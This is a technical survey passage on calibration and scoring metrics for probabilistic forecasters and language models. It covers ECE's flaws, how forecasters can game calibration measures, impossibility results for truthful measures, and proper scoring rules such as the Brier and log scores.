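A developer who keeps whichever version of a model has the lowest ECE would choose B over A almost every time, even with no intention of hiding information. Lu and colleagues found the reversal late in the training of an image classifier, when more accurate saved versions began to look worse calibrated. Error measures designed to be lowest for truthful reports did not show this reversal. The experiment did not measure how often developers have released a worse model because they selected by ECE.

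Recalibration can also make the reported probabilities more alike. Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, tested the extreme case on a widely used image classifier. They measured its accuracy on 10,000 images, then used that accuracy as its confidence for every one of another 40,000. They compared the result with temperature scaling, a standard method that divides the model's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities.

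| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 85.1% | 0.094 | 0.227 |
| Temperature scaling | 85.1% | 0.026 | 0.220 |
| Same confidence every time | 85.1% | 0.002 | 0.275 |

The constant forecaster had by far the lowest ECE, and smooth ECE gave the same ranking. Accuracy couldn't reveal the problem because the predicted labels had not changed. The Brier score did get worse, although part of the increase came from dividing the remaining probability equally among the other 999 labels. Chidambaram and Ge constructed this example as a warning, but they also list influential papers that report only accuracy and ECE or its close relatives, including early studies of language models answering questions. They argue that those measures alone could not have revealed a constant forecaster, though they do not dispute the papers' findings, many of which later work has confirmed.

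Some methods developed to improve models also flatten confidence, though less severely. Label smoothing trains a classifier towards a target below 100% for the correct label, and mixup trains it on blends of two images. *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (2023) found that both lowered the overall ECE but made correct answers harder to tell from wrong ones by their confidence. Such methods lower confidence on every case, including easy ones that the model gets right. The paper also shows that calibration and the separation of correct from wrong answers can improve together.

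*On Deep Neural Network Calibration by Regularization and its Impact on Refinement* (2021) gives a formula that helps explain this. If a model is overconfident in every bin, the gaps all have the same sign, so its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. For example, a model with 90% average confidence and 75% accuracy has an ECE of 15 points. Any change that lowers average confidence to 85% reduces the ECE to 10 points, as long as accuracy stays at 75% and every bin stays overconfident. The reduction is the same whether the model became less sure of its wrong answers, which would help users, or of its right ones.

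Training a language model to state its confidence can lower its calibration error while making its confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems, first fine-tuning it on confidence targets based on how often it had solved each problem. On general questions unlike the training data, fine-tuning lowered its ECE from 0.47 to 0.25, but it also lowered the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, from 66% to 61%. On mathematics, that chance rose from 72% to 80%. The fine-tuned model was still better overall on the general questions, with a Brier score of 0.29 instead of 0.45, because the original had been so overconfident. Reinforcement learning after the fine-tuning raised the chance on general questions from 61% to about 71%.

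A developer who uses ECE to choose between ways of obtaining confidence can pick the less informative one, just as when choosing between models. In Ghosh and colleagues' comparison, stated confidence had a lower ECE than agreement between repeated answers, but it was less informative and had a worse Brier score (0.171 against 0.147).

Language models may also report coarse values without any training or selection for calibration. Qwen3-32B, for example, gave only eight different confidence values on a set of film-review sentences. Merdjanovska and colleagues consider a user who wants at least 98% accuracy on the answers that remain after discarding the least confident ones. With the eight values, the user has to discard 40% of the answers, because so few values allow only a few possible cut-offs. With the finer values that the researchers derived from token probabilities, discarding 28% is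 enough. Over four data sets, the average ECE of the two methods was almost identical, at 0.235 and 0.234, so an evaluator looking only at ECE would have missed the advantage of the finer values.

An evaluator can also hide information by using fewer bins. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) notes that ECE usually gets smaller as the number of bins falls, and that the measure has no rule for when to stop reducing them. An evaluator who tries several numbers of bins and reports the lowest error will therefore tend to choose very few. The paper does not document anyone exploiting this.

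### Does more data solve the problem?

A larger test set reduces the sampling noise that puts A behind B, but A still has the higher expected error. With 100,000 cases instead of 1,000, A's expected ECE falls from 0.032 to 0.0032 and B's from 0.013 to 0.0013, so A's is still about 2.5 times B's. Lu and colleagues give the general rule for a fixed number of bins, m. With n cases, the truthful forecaster's error is of order √(m/n) and the constant forecaster's is of order 1/√n, so their ratio depends on the number of bins, not the amount of data.

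Adding bins as the data grow is sensible because wide bins can hide real errors, but it makes the ratio worse. Hartline and colleagues mention using the cube root of the number of cases, or 10 bins for 1,000 cases and 100 for a million. As the number of cases grows from 1,000 to a million, the expected ECE of a truthful forecaster whose reports are spread evenly from 0 to 100% falls from about 0.031 to 0.0031. The error of a constant 50% falls from 0.013 to 0.0004, so the truthful forecaster's error goes from 2.5 times the constant's to almost 8 times.

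More data does expose a constant forecast that is wrong. At 10,000 cases, A's expected error is 0.010, while the forecaster that always says 53% still has an expected error of about 0.030. Evaluators can also estimate the noise by simulation and correct for it. But a perfect correction would give both A and B an expected error of zero, even though A knows every true probability and B knows only the base rate.

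Real models do worse than A in such a comparison because they are rarely perfectly calibrated. In Chidambaram and Ge's test, which used 40,000 images and 15 bins, a calibrated model would have an expected ECE of less than 0.008. The real model's ECE was 0.026 after temperature scaling, so most of it was real miscalibration, which a larger test set would not remove. The constant confidence almost exactly equalled the model's accuracy, so it would still have the lower ECE with a million images.

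## How a forecaster can repair its record as outcomes arrive

### Cancelling a coin flip

A forecaster that always reports the same probability lowers its measured error by hiding what it knows about every case. A forecaster that sees each outcome before making its next report can instead limit its misreports to cases where they cancel an earlier error. Haghtalab and colleagues demonstrate this with blocks of three steps. Each block has a fair coin flip, then an outcome that is always 0, then one that is always 1, and the forecaster knows this pattern.

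An honest forecaster reports 50% for each flip and 0% or 100% for every other step. Over 300 steps, its reports of 0% and 100% are always right, but the 100 flips rarely split exactly in half. Their observed frequency differs from 50% by about 4 percentage points on average. Flips make up a third of the steps, so the expected ECE is about 0.013.

A dishonest forecaster also reports 50% for the flip, but then reports 50% again in the same block, for the sure 0 if the flip gave 1, or the sure 1 if the flip gave 0. It therefore reports 50% on 200 steps, exactly 100 of which have the outcome 1. Its other reports are all correct, so its ECE is exactly zero however the coins land. Its mean squared error doubles from 0.083 to 0.167, because 200 steps instead of 100 have a squared error of 0.25.

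The false reports also harm users. With the 80% threshold used earlier, someone relying on the honest forecaster acts on every step that is certain to be 1 and gains 100 over the 300 steps. The dishonest forecaster reports 50% before that step in about half the blocks, so its user gains only about 50. That user still has no swap regret, because no other rule for acting on the same reports would have gained more.

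Repair can also be much less conspicuous. Gokul and colleagues describe a version in which all the flips come first, then all the zeros, then all the ones. If 56 of 100 flips give 1, the forecaster can also say 50% before 12 of the zeros, so that 56 of the 112 steps forecast at 50% give 1. On average, about eight false reports are enough, and they raise the mean squared error only from 0.083 to 0.090.

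### Repair by small corrections

A forecaster can also repair its record when no outcome is certain. Ji and Gu (2026), in *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration*, explain how this works for fair coin flips. Suppose a forecaster has always said 50% and has seen 10 more ones than expected. If it says 51% for the next 1,000 flips, there will on average be 10 fewer ones than forecast. The smooth calibration error gives almost the same weight to reports of 50% and 51%, so the surplus and the shortfall nearly cancel. The small difference it allows between the weights adds only about 0.01 × 0.01 per flip, or 0.1 over the 1,000 flips.

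New flips keep adding chance errors, so the forecaster has to keep adjusting. Its total smooth error over T flips still grows only like a power of log T, while an honest forecaster's grows like √T. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that the same gap exists for all independent events whose probabilities stay away from 0 and 1.

This method doesn't work against ECE without bins, because that measure treats 50% and 51% as unrelated values. Smooth measures are continuous, which stops them from jumping but also lets errors at neighbouring values cancel. Fixed bins allow the same cancellation if both values fall in one bin.

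### Calibration without knowledge

A forecaster can achieve calibration by repair alone, without knowing anything about what it is forecasting. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) describes forecasting as a game against an opponent who chooses the outcomes. A forecaster that never randomises loses this game. In Dawid's 1985 example, it rains whenever the forecast is below 50% and stays dry otherwise, so every forecast is wrong by at least 50 points. But if the forecaster draws each report at random, and the opponent has to choose the outcome without seeing the draw, the forecaster can bring its reports as close to the observed frequencies as it likes.

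Foster published a simple algorithm for this in 1999. The forecaster uses only a fixed set of values, such as multiples of 10%, and for each value keeps a tally of how many more or fewer rainy days there have been than forecast. Suppose there is a surplus of 6 rainy days at 40% and a shortfall of 3 at 50%. A dry day after a 40% forecast would reduce the surplus, and a rainy day after a 50% forecast would reduce the shortfall. The forecaster chooses between the two at random, saying 40% with probability 1/3 and 50% with probability 2/3. At these odds, the sum of the squared tallies grows by less than 1 on average, whether or not it rains.

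If no value has a tally of zero, the forecaster can always find a value with a surplus just below one with a shortfall, because 0% can only have a surplus and 100% only a shortfall. Even though the forecaster ignores current weather conditions, the tallies become small over time compared with the number of days, apart from an error that depends on the spacing of the values.

Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration: Respice, Adspice, Prospice*, give a proof that does not need an explicit algorithm:

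1. Suppose the opponent has to announce in advance how it will randomise. The forecaster can then work out the probability of rain each day, given the weather so far, and report it to the nearest allowed value. Over a long enough period, this gives a low calibration error.
2. The forecaster can do this for every strategy the opponent might announce.
3. By the minimax theorem of game theory, the forecaster therefore has a single randomised strategy that does equally well without any announcement.

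### Can any test detect ignorance?

An ignorant forecaster can also pass stricter calibration tests. An evaluator might check calibration separately on even days, on days after rain, or on any other set of days that a computer program could select using past data. According to Foster and Vohra's survey, a randomising forecaster can eventually pass all these checks at once, on every possible sequence of outcomes.

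Alvaro Sandroni proved a much more general result in 2003. Suppose a test must reach a verdict by a fixed date, and a forecaster who reports the true probabilities has at least a 95% chance of passing. Then a forecaster who knows nothing about the events can use a randomised procedure that also has at least a 95% chance of passing, whatever happens. The proof again uses the minimax theorem, but the forecaster's goal is now to pass the test rather than to keep calibration error low. Keeping the test secret doesn't help, because a forecaster can treat a secret test as a random choice among known ones. *Calibration and Expert Testing* (Olszewski, 2015) surveys the large literature that followed.

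Later researchers found exceptions by dropping one of the theorem's assumptions. *A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) constructs a test that rarely fails a forecaster who knows the true probabilities and that an ignorant forecaster cannot reliably pass. But the test has no deadline, and it depends on the forecaster's whole method, including the forecasts that would have followed events that never took place. Lance Fortnow and Vohra designed a fast test that an ignorant forecaster could pass only by factoring large numbers, which is thought to be very hard. The strategies in Sandroni's theorem may therefore require far more computation than the test.

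Comparing forecasters is more practical. If one of two forecasters knows the true probabilities, a fairly simple test can identify that forecaster within a fixed time. But if neither knows them, both can still pass a comparative test with false forecasts.

Foster and Hart conclude that evaluators should judge expertise by the Brier score, because a forecaster can always make its calibration error small. Foster and Vohra add in their survey that evaluators can use proper scoring rules, such as the Brier score, to compare two forecasters but not to certify a single forecaster, because the best achievable score depends on how predictable the events are, which the evaluator doesn't know.

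Calibration tests still detect miscalibrated forecasters who don't try to game them. The survey quotes Philip Tetlock's finding that, between 1985 and 2005, optimistic pundits gave a 65% probability to favourable scenarios that came true only 15% of the time. The pundits could have passed a calibration test by randomising their forecasts and keeping tallies.

### How quickly repair works

How much an ignorant forecaster can achieve in practice depends on how fast its error falls. Theoretical papers usually report the total error over T steps, not the average, so a total of √T means an average of 1/√T. The table gives the best known results when an opponent chooses the outcomes. The averages ignore constant factors, so they are only rough orders of magnitude.

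| Measure | Total error a forecaster can guarantee | Total error an opponent can force | Average over a million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | T^0.663 | T^0.544 | between 0.002 and 0.01 |
| Smooth calibration error | √T | √T | 0.001 |
| Distance to calibration | √T | √T | 0.001 |

For ECE, Foster and Vohra's method gave a total error of T^(2/3) over T steps, and nobody improved the exponent for more than two decades. Dagan and colleagues lowered it in 2025 by an unspecified amount. Dai and Fishelson (2026), in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)*, proved the first explicit exponent below 2/3, which is 0.662942288. At a million steps, this reduces the average error by only about 5%, ignoring constants. Their proof uses a board game in which one player places plus and minus signs, representing errors in either direction, and tries to leave as few on the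 board as possible. It shows that a suitable forecaster exists but doesn't provide an efficient way to run it. *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound* (2026) gives an efficient algorithm with an exponent below 2/3.

For smooth calibration error, Ji and Gu closed the gap between the two bounds in November 2026. The best previous opponent used fair coin flips and could force a total error of only T^(1/3), because forecasters can repair their record on such flips while adding little error. Ji and Gu's opponent makes repair add more error. When there have been more ones than forecast, it makes a 1 more likely at the next step. To reduce the surplus, the forecaster has to report a probability even higher than this increased true probability. Its high forecasts are then too high and its low forecasts too low, which increases the smooth calibration error. If the forecaster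 instead lets the surplus grow to √T/3, the opponent produces only ones from then on, so the surplus can never shrink again.

A forecaster can do well on the smooth measures without randomising. Ji and Gu cite a deterministic algorithm whose total distance to calibration is at most 2√T + 1 on every sequence of T steps, or about 0.002 per step over a million steps.

### Which measures reward honesty?

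A measure that anyone can satisfy without knowledge might still be useful if it gave informed forecasters no reason to lie. In 2024, Haghtalab and colleagues checked existing measures for this property, and also for completeness and soundness. A measure is complete if its average error goes to zero for calibrated forecasters as data grow, and sound if its average error doesn't go to zero for miscalibrated ones. To test for incentives to lie, they looked for sequences on which an honest forecaster's expected error is much higher than the lowest achievable.

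ECE and the largest swap regret of any user are complete and sound but have the widest gap. On some sequences, a dishonest forecaster has an error of zero while the honest one's total error grows in proportion to T. The block example produces such a gap for ECE without bins if every coin has a slightly different known bias, such as 50.001% or 50.002%. The honest forecaster then reports a different probability for every flip, so each flip counts as an error of about 0.5 and the average over all steps is about 0.17. A forecaster that reports 50% twice per block still has an error of zero.

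Smooth calibration error, distance to calibration, interval calibration error and the Laplace kernel error are also complete and sound. Their gap runs from zero to an amount proportional to √T, as in the original block example. U-calibration error is the most that any user could have gained by ignoring the forecasts and relying on one fixed probability. Its gap runs from a constant to √T. Qiao and Zhao later found sequences with a wider gap, from √T to T.

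Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster can't lower its expected penalty by misreporting. But proper scoring rules aren't complete, because an honest forecaster's average penalty need not approach zero. For fair coin flips, its average Brier score is 0.25 however long the sequence is. Haghtalab and colleagues designed a measure that is complete, sound and approximately truthful, because no existing measure was.

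### Scoring random subsets of the record

The subsampled smooth calibration error includes each step with probability 1/2, computes the smooth calibration error on the included steps, and averages the result over all possible selections. This makes repair less effective because a false report cancels an earlier error only when the selection includes both steps.

In the original block example, random selection removes the dishonest forecaster's advantage entirely. Half the selections leave out any given flip, so each flip adds 0 to an honest forecaster's total with probability 1/2, and +½ or −½ with probability 1/4 each. A dishonest forecaster makes two opposite errors in each block. A selection includes only the positive error with probability 1/4 and only the negative error with probability 1/4. Otherwise it includes both or neither, and the block adds 0. The odds are the same as for the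 honest forecaster, so both have the same expected error, about 0.009 over 300 steps.

In the version with all the flips first, the forecaster can still lower its expected error by misreporting, from about 0.009 to 0.007. It needs only about eight false reports, which add very little new error and still cancel much of the surplus or shortfall that an honest forecaster would have in a typical selection. The measure is therefore only approximately truthful. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that an honest forecaster's expected error is always within a constant factor of the lowest possible, regardless of the number of steps.

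The proof relies on the random selection, because errors that cancel across the full record won't cancel in most subsets. Every forecaster therefore has a minimum error that depends on how unpredictable the outcomes are, and the honest forecaster's error is at most a constant multiple of that minimum. Even when an opponent chooses the outcomes, a deterministic forecaster can keep the total error to order √T.

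### Protecting users as well

Like other smooth measures, the subsampled smooth error can be low even when the forecasts lead to bad decisions. Qiao and Zhao looked for an approximately truthful measure that also limits users' regret, meaning the payoff a user loses by trusting the forecasts instead of a single fixed probability, such as the base rate.

U-calibration error limits this regret by definition, but it also rewards forecasters for exaggerating their uncertainty, even after random subsampling. Qiao and Zhao's alternative is the step calibration error, the largest total error among all reports at or below some cut-off:

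step calibration error = max over cut-offs a of |Σ (outcome − report) over steps with report ≤ a|

Dividing this error by the number of steps gives the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic described earlier. Qiao and Zhao also define a subsampled version, which averages the error over random selections of steps. This version limits every user's regret up to a constant factor, and it is truthful within a constant factor when outcomes are independent.

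Qiao and Zhao prove that when outcomes are dependent, honest forecasts can have a total error of order T over T forecasts, even though another strategy would keep it to about √T. This holds for any measure that limits the regret of users who act on the forecasts and gives a total error of only about √T to someone who says 50% for fair coin flips.

A sequence of almost fair coins shows where the conflict comes from. After each 1, every later coin has a slightly higher probability of landing 1 than the coin just flipped, and after each 0, a slightly lower one. The differences can be as small as a billionth. By the end, there is a cut-off such that every coin that landed 1 had a probability below it and every coin that landed 0 had a probability above it. A user who acted only when an honest forecast was above this cut-off would have been wrong every time. Any measure that limits regret must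 therefore give the honest forecaster a large error. But the outcomes look like fair coin flips, so a forecaster who always says 50% gets a small error.

Such a sequence depends on extremely precise probabilities, so Qiao and Zhao also consider the case where random noise of size c perturbs each one. The subsampled step error is then truthful up to a factor of order √(log(1/c)), plus an amount that grows only like a power of a logarithm. Reducing the noise from 0.1 to 0.001 raises the factor by only about 70%. The guarantee may not apply to real forecasts if the forecaster's information clusters at particular values instead of varying in this way.

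### Why exact truthfulness is impossible

Haghtalab and colleagues left open whether a sequential measure could be complete, sound and exactly truthful. In the batch setting, where nobody can react to outcomes, Hartline and colleagues found a measure with all three properties. Gokul and colleagues proved in August 2026 that no such measure exists in the sequential setting, even if all the outcomes are independent.

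The argument relies on a case where an honest forecaster is very unlucky. Suppose there are 10 fair coin flips followed by 10 outcomes that are always 1. The chance that every flip gives 0 is 1 in 1,024. When that happens, the honest forecaster says 50% ten times without the event happening, then says 100% ten times and is right. A dishonest forecaster can copy the honest one in all other runs, but keep saying 50% in this one. It ends with 20 reports of 50% and 10 events, which looks perfectly calibrated. The measure uses only reports and outcomes, so it can't account for the honest forecaster's bad luck. With enough steps, a complete and sound measure has to give the dishonest record a lower error. Since the two forecasters are identical in every other run, the dishonest one has the lower expected error.

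This version assumes the measure ignores the order of the steps. To remove that assumption, Gokul and colleagues compare two kinds of random record. In a calibrated record, every report is 50% and every outcome is a fair coin flip. In a miscalibrated record, each step is equally likely to be a report of 50% followed by a 0 or a report of 100% followed by a 1, so an event given 50% never happens. They change the calibrated record into the miscalibrated record one step at a time. The expected error is higher at the end than at the start, so at least one change must raise it.

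Each change matters only when the outcome is 1, when it raises the report from 50% to 100%. So at some step, after some particular history, reporting 50% before a 1 must give a lower expected error than reporting 100%. Gokul and colleagues then construct a sequence of independent events in which this history can occur, the outcome at that step is certain to be 1, and all later outcomes are fair coin flips. A forecaster that reports 50% at that step after that history, and is honest otherwise, has a lower expected error than one that is always honest.

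The gain may be tiny because the history may be very rare. For 100 steps, the proof guarantees a gain of only about 3 × 10⁻³² times the difference in expected error between the two kinds of record. Commonly used measures reward dishonesty far more than this minimum. Gokul and colleagues also prove that the largest possible gain can't shrink at any fixed exponential rate as the number of steps grows.

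Weaker definitions of completeness and soundness don't avoid the problem. Suppose a measure is exactly truthful for all sequences, including those with dependent outcomes, and each event has a 75% chance. Then a forecaster who honestly says 75% every time has an expected error at least a third as large as that of one who always says 50%, however many steps there are. So if the measure keeps penalising the false forecast, the honest forecaster's error can't go to zero.

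Pahan Dewasurendra independently proved related impossibility results in two 2026 manuscripts. According to Gokul and colleagues, those results assume that the measure rewards honesty even when outcomes depend on one another, while their own main theorem assumes this only for independent outcomes. Dewasurendra's definitions of completeness and soundness are closer to the weaker ones used by Haghtalab and colleagues.

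### Subtracting the noise

Gokul and colleagues also show how to get extremely close to exact truthfulness. An honest forecaster has a reason to repair its record only because chance gives it a positive error. Their construction removes most of that error in advance:

new error = max(calibration error − threshold, 0) + weight × mean squared error

The calibration error can be the smooth or the Laplace kernel error, among others. The threshold is well above the error an honest forecaster usually gets by chance, so the term with the threshold is almost always zero for honest reports. Both the threshold and the weight shrink towards zero as the number of steps grows, which keeps the measure complete and sound.

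The squared error is needed because, in rare cases, an honest forecaster exceeds the threshold. Without it, a dishonest forecaster might have an expected error of zero, which would make the honest forecaster's error infinitely many times larger. The squared error gives every forecaster a positive minimum, which only honest reports reach.

In the block example with 300 steps, the threshold and the weight can both be 0.24. The honest forecaster's calibration error of 0.013 is far below the threshold, so its new error is 0.24 × 0.083, or 0.02. Repair can't help the dishonest forecaster any further, and its doubled squared error gives it a new error of 0.04.

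With the smooth calibration error, the honest forecaster's expected error is at most 1 + exp(−T^(1−2α)/64) times the lowest possible, once T is large enough. The evaluator chooses α between 0 and 1/2, which sets the threshold at T^(−α). A smaller α brings the factor closer to 1 but raises the threshold. The kernel version has a more explicit guarantee, under which honest reports with α = 1/4 come within about 7% of the lowest possible error for 1,000 steps and within far less than 0.001% for 10,000.

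The drawback is that the thresholds are large, at 0.18 for 1,000 steps and 0.1 for 10,000. Someone who always says 58% for events that happen half the time has a kernel error of about 0.08, so with 10,000 steps the threshold removes all of it. The mistake then affects only the squared error, where it adds 0.1 × 0.08², or 0.0006. When every forecaster in a comparison has a kernel error below the threshold, the new measure is the Brier score multiplied by the weight, so it ranks them the same way the Brier score does.

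## Scoring rules that reward reporting the true probability

### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

A scoring rule gives each forecast a number based on the report and the outcome. It is proper if no report has a better expected score than the forecaster's true belief, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse one. The proof for the Brier score takes one line. A forecaster who believes an event has probability q and reports p expects a squared error of

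q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

If a forecaster believes an event has probability q and reports p, their expected Brier score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), where lower is better. The second term doesn't depend on the report, and the first is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise, so only reporting q minimizes the expected score. A forecaster who believes 70% and reports 90% adds 0.04 to their expected score.

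Gneiting and Raftery (2005) point out in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that counting right answers is proper but not strictly proper. A forecaster that believes an event is 70% likely gets the same expected count whether it reports 51% or 99%.

Other natural scores reward dishonesty. If the penalty is the unsquared gap between report and outcome, a forecaster who believes 70% expects a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70% but 0.30 for reporting 100%. Jolliffe and Stephenson's *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* gives a condition that explains the difference between this score and a proper one. A slightly higher report lowers the penalty if the event happens and raises it if the event doesn't. Under a proper score, these effects, weighted by their probabilities, balance when the report matches the forecaster's belief. At 80%, the increase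 after a non-event must therefore be four times the reduction after an event. Squared error has this ratio, but under the unsquared gap the two effects are always equal.

### The log score

Infinitely many scores meet this condition. The best known after the Brier score is the log score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. The table shows the penalty under each score when an event doesn't happen.

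| Reported probability | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 99.9% | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 100% | 1 | infinite |

A single wrong report of 100% makes the average log score infinite, however good the other forecasts are. An evaluator can keep the average finite by capping reports at 99.9%, but the choice of cap determines the penalty for such a mistake.

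The two scores differ most for rare events. Suppose an event has a 1% chance. Under the Brier score, reporting 2% and reporting 0.01% are about equally bad, because both are about one percentage point off. Under the log score, the expected penalty for misreporting is about 12 times as large for 0.01% as for 2%.

Gneiting and Raftery describe how every proper score for yes/no events amounts to a weighted average of the losses of users who act at different probability thresholds, so choosing a score means choosing those weights. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. The log score weights a threshold t by 1/(t(1 − t)), so a user who acts at 1% counts about 25 times as much as one who acts at 50%. The log score is therefore a better fit for rare disasters, if the evaluator can accept that a few confident mistakes may dominate the average.

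The log score can also reward odd behaviour when the forecast is a probability density. In a 2005 machine learning challenge, the quantities being forecast took only certain values, so forecasters could improve their scores by putting very tall spikes in the density at those values. Gneiting and Raftery note that the problem disappears if the evaluator scores cumulative probabilities instead.

### The two forecasters again

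Forecaster A, who reports the true probability of each of the 1,000 cases, has an expected Brier score equal to the average of p(1 − p) over the ten values of p, which is 0.1675. Forecaster B, who always says 50%, scores 0.25 regardless of the outcomes. The gap of 0.0825 is about 13 times its standard error of about 0.0063, so no realistic sample of 1,000 cases would put B ahead, although B has the lower expected calibration error (ECE). Even with 50 cases, the gap would be about three standard errors. A also does better on the log score, with 0.50 to B's 0.69.

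### Murphy's decomposition

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three parts. Grouping the cases by reported probability gives

Brier score = calibration term − resolution + base rate × (1 − base rate)

The calibration term is the average squared gap between the reported probability and the observed frequency in each group of forecasts. Resolution is the average squared distance between each group's observed frequency and the base rate, so it measures how informative the forecasts are. The last term is the variance of the outcomes, which the forecaster can't change.

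The table applies this to A and B (ignoring sampling noise), to the 1,000 invented forecasts used earlier to compute an ECE, and to two language models on KalshiBench. The figures for the models come from Nel's published ten-bin reliability tables.

| Forecaster | Calibration term | Resolution | Outcome variance | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, true probabilities | 0 | 0.0825 | 0.25 | 0.1675 |
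| B, always 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Invented forecasts | 0.0039 | 0.0944 | 0.2445 | 0.1541 |
| The same, all replaced by 43.7% | 0.0001 | 0 | 0.2445 | 0.2446 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.020 | 0.034 | 0.241 | 0.227 |
| GPT-5.2-XHigh | 0.193 | 0.004 | 0.241 | 0.430 |

Replacing the invented forecasts with their average almost eliminates the calibration term but also eliminates the resolution, and the Brier score rises from 0.154 to 0.245. A forecaster judged on the calibration term alone would score better by reporting this average instead of its actual probability for each case.

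Sampling noise biases the individual terms of the score but not its expected total. In a sample of 1,000 cases, chance adds about 0.0017 to A's calibration term and 0.00025 to B's, so B looks better calibrated. But chance also raises A's measured resolution by almost as much, and a small change in the outcome variance offsets the rest, so A's expected total is still 0.1675.

A forecaster can also game a score that measures only resolution. One that reports 5% when it believes 95%, and 95% when it believes 5%, has the same resolution as an honest forecaster. Giving every case a slightly different probability raises measured resolution to its maximum, because each group of cases with the same forecast then contains only one outcome.

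Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* shows that the calibration and resolution terms are differences between the scores of three sets of forecasts: the original reports, the reports replaced by the observed frequency of their group, and the base rate. For the invented forecasts, these score 0.1541, 0.1501 and 0.2445. The calibration term, 0.0039, is how much recalibration would lower the score. The resolution term, 0.0944, is how much lower the recalibrated forecasts score than the base rate. The same subtraction works for the log score or any other proper score.

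When a bin contains different reported probabilities, the three parts of the Brier score may not add up to the actual score. For GPT-5.2-XHigh they add up to 0.430, while Nel reports a score of 0.433. Calculating the parts as differences between scores avoids this mismatch, but the calibration term still depends on how the evaluator recalibrates. If every reported probability is different and forms its own group, recalibration replaces each one with its outcome, and the calibration term equals the entire Brier score.

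The parts also help diagnose real systems. GPT-5.2-XHigh's resolution of 0.004 is about what chance alone would produce, so its numbers carried almost no information about whether the answer was yes. This fits the earlier explanation that it was stating its confidence in its own answer. Claude's calibration term of 0.020 cancels more than half the benefit from its resolution, although both figures are partly noise because there were only 300 questions.

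### Why it is not a calibration measure

Haghtalab and colleagues found that proper scoring rules aren't complete, meaning they can penalize a forecaster who reports the true probabilities. For example, a forecaster who says 50% for every fair coin flip gets a Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. Someone who says 90% for events that always happen gets 0.01, despite being ten percentage points off each time. When the forecasts are a system's confidence in its own answers, the score also depends on how many answers are correct.

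Subtracting q(1 − q) from the expected score leaves (p − q)², which is zero for honest forecasts, but evaluators can do this only if they know q, the true probability of each case.

### Skill relative to the base rate

A skill score adjusts for difficulty by comparing a forecaster with a simple reference, usually the base rate:

skill = 1 − Brier score / Brier score of the reference

A perfect forecaster has a skill of 1, and one that only matches the reference has a skill of 0. B's skill is 0, and A's is 1 − 0.1675/0.25, or 0.33. Even knowing the true probabilities doesn't bring the skill near 1 here, because the outcomes are partly random.

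On KalshiBench, always reporting the base rate gets a Brier score of 0.241. Claude's skill was 0.057, and the other four models had negative skill, from −0.41 to −0.80. Nel concludes that only Claude did better than the base rate, but the bin data suggest that its lead of 0.014 was only about one standard error, so it may have been luck. GPT-5.2-XHigh had the worst skill by a wide margin, at −0.80. But if its numbers are read as confidence in its own answers, Nel's published averages imply a Brier score of roughly 0.25, close to the base rate's, which would give it about zero skill.

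Dividing by a reference score can create an incentive to misreport. If the evaluator takes the base rate from earlier data, the reference score is a constant and the skill score remains proper. If the base rate comes from the test cases, the reference score depends on the outcomes. The same squared error then lowers the skill score more when the outcomes happen to be lopsided, so a forecaster can gain slightly by shifting the reported probabilities towards values that score well in such samples. Murphy showed that this gain becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows.

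Forecasters who know nothing about individual cases can get different scores. With a base rate of 50%, always saying 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25, always saying 60% gets 0.26, and drawing probabilities at random between 0 and 100% gets 0.33 on average. Jolliffe and Stephenson prove that no proper score that averages over separate forecasts can give all such forecasters the same expected score. Equal scores would require the balance between the penalties for events and non-events to stay the same whatever probability is reported, but a score must vary that balance with the reported probability to reward honest reports. They suggest comparing a system with the best uninformed forecaster.

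A reference forecast that is too weak can make a system look better than it is. Siegert examined forecasts of European summer temperatures over 27 years, using a score that extends squared error to forecasts of numerical quantities. The forecasts had a skill of about 0.36 relative to the historical distribution of temperatures, but only about 0.23 relative to a simple model that picks up some of the warming trend by using the previous summer's temperature.

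### EURO

In 2026, Subramani and colleagues proposed another score, expected utility renormalized by the oracle (EURO), for methods that estimate whether a language model's answer is right. The user trusts an answer if the method's confidence in it exceeds a threshold t. Trusting a right answer earns 1 − t, and rejecting a wrong one earns t. EURO is the total earned divided by what an oracle that knew which answers were right would earn. The area under the curve of EURO against t summarises performance across all thresholds.

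The idea was tested on four artificial estimators for a model that gets half its answers right. The ECE and Brier figures in this table do not account for sampling noise.

| Estimator | ECE | Brier score | Area under EURO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle: 100% if right, 0% if wrong | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 75% if right, 25% if wrong | 0.25 | 0.063 | 0.94 |
| Always 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Random, from 25% to 75% | 0.125 | 0.271 | 0.73 |

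ECE gives a constant estimator as good a score as the oracle, and it gives the worst score to an estimator that perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones. The area under EURO ranks all four estimators sensibly.

The Brier score does too, and in this test the two are equivalent. When half of n answers are right, the oracle earns n/2 at every threshold. A right answer with confidence c is rejected at every threshold t from c to 1, losing 1 − t each time, for a total of (1 − c)²/2. A wrong answer is trusted at every threshold below c, and its losses total c²/2. Summing these losses over all answers and dividing by n/2 gives the average squared error. The area is therefore 1 minus the Brier score, which matches the 0.75 that Subramani and colleagues report for the constant.

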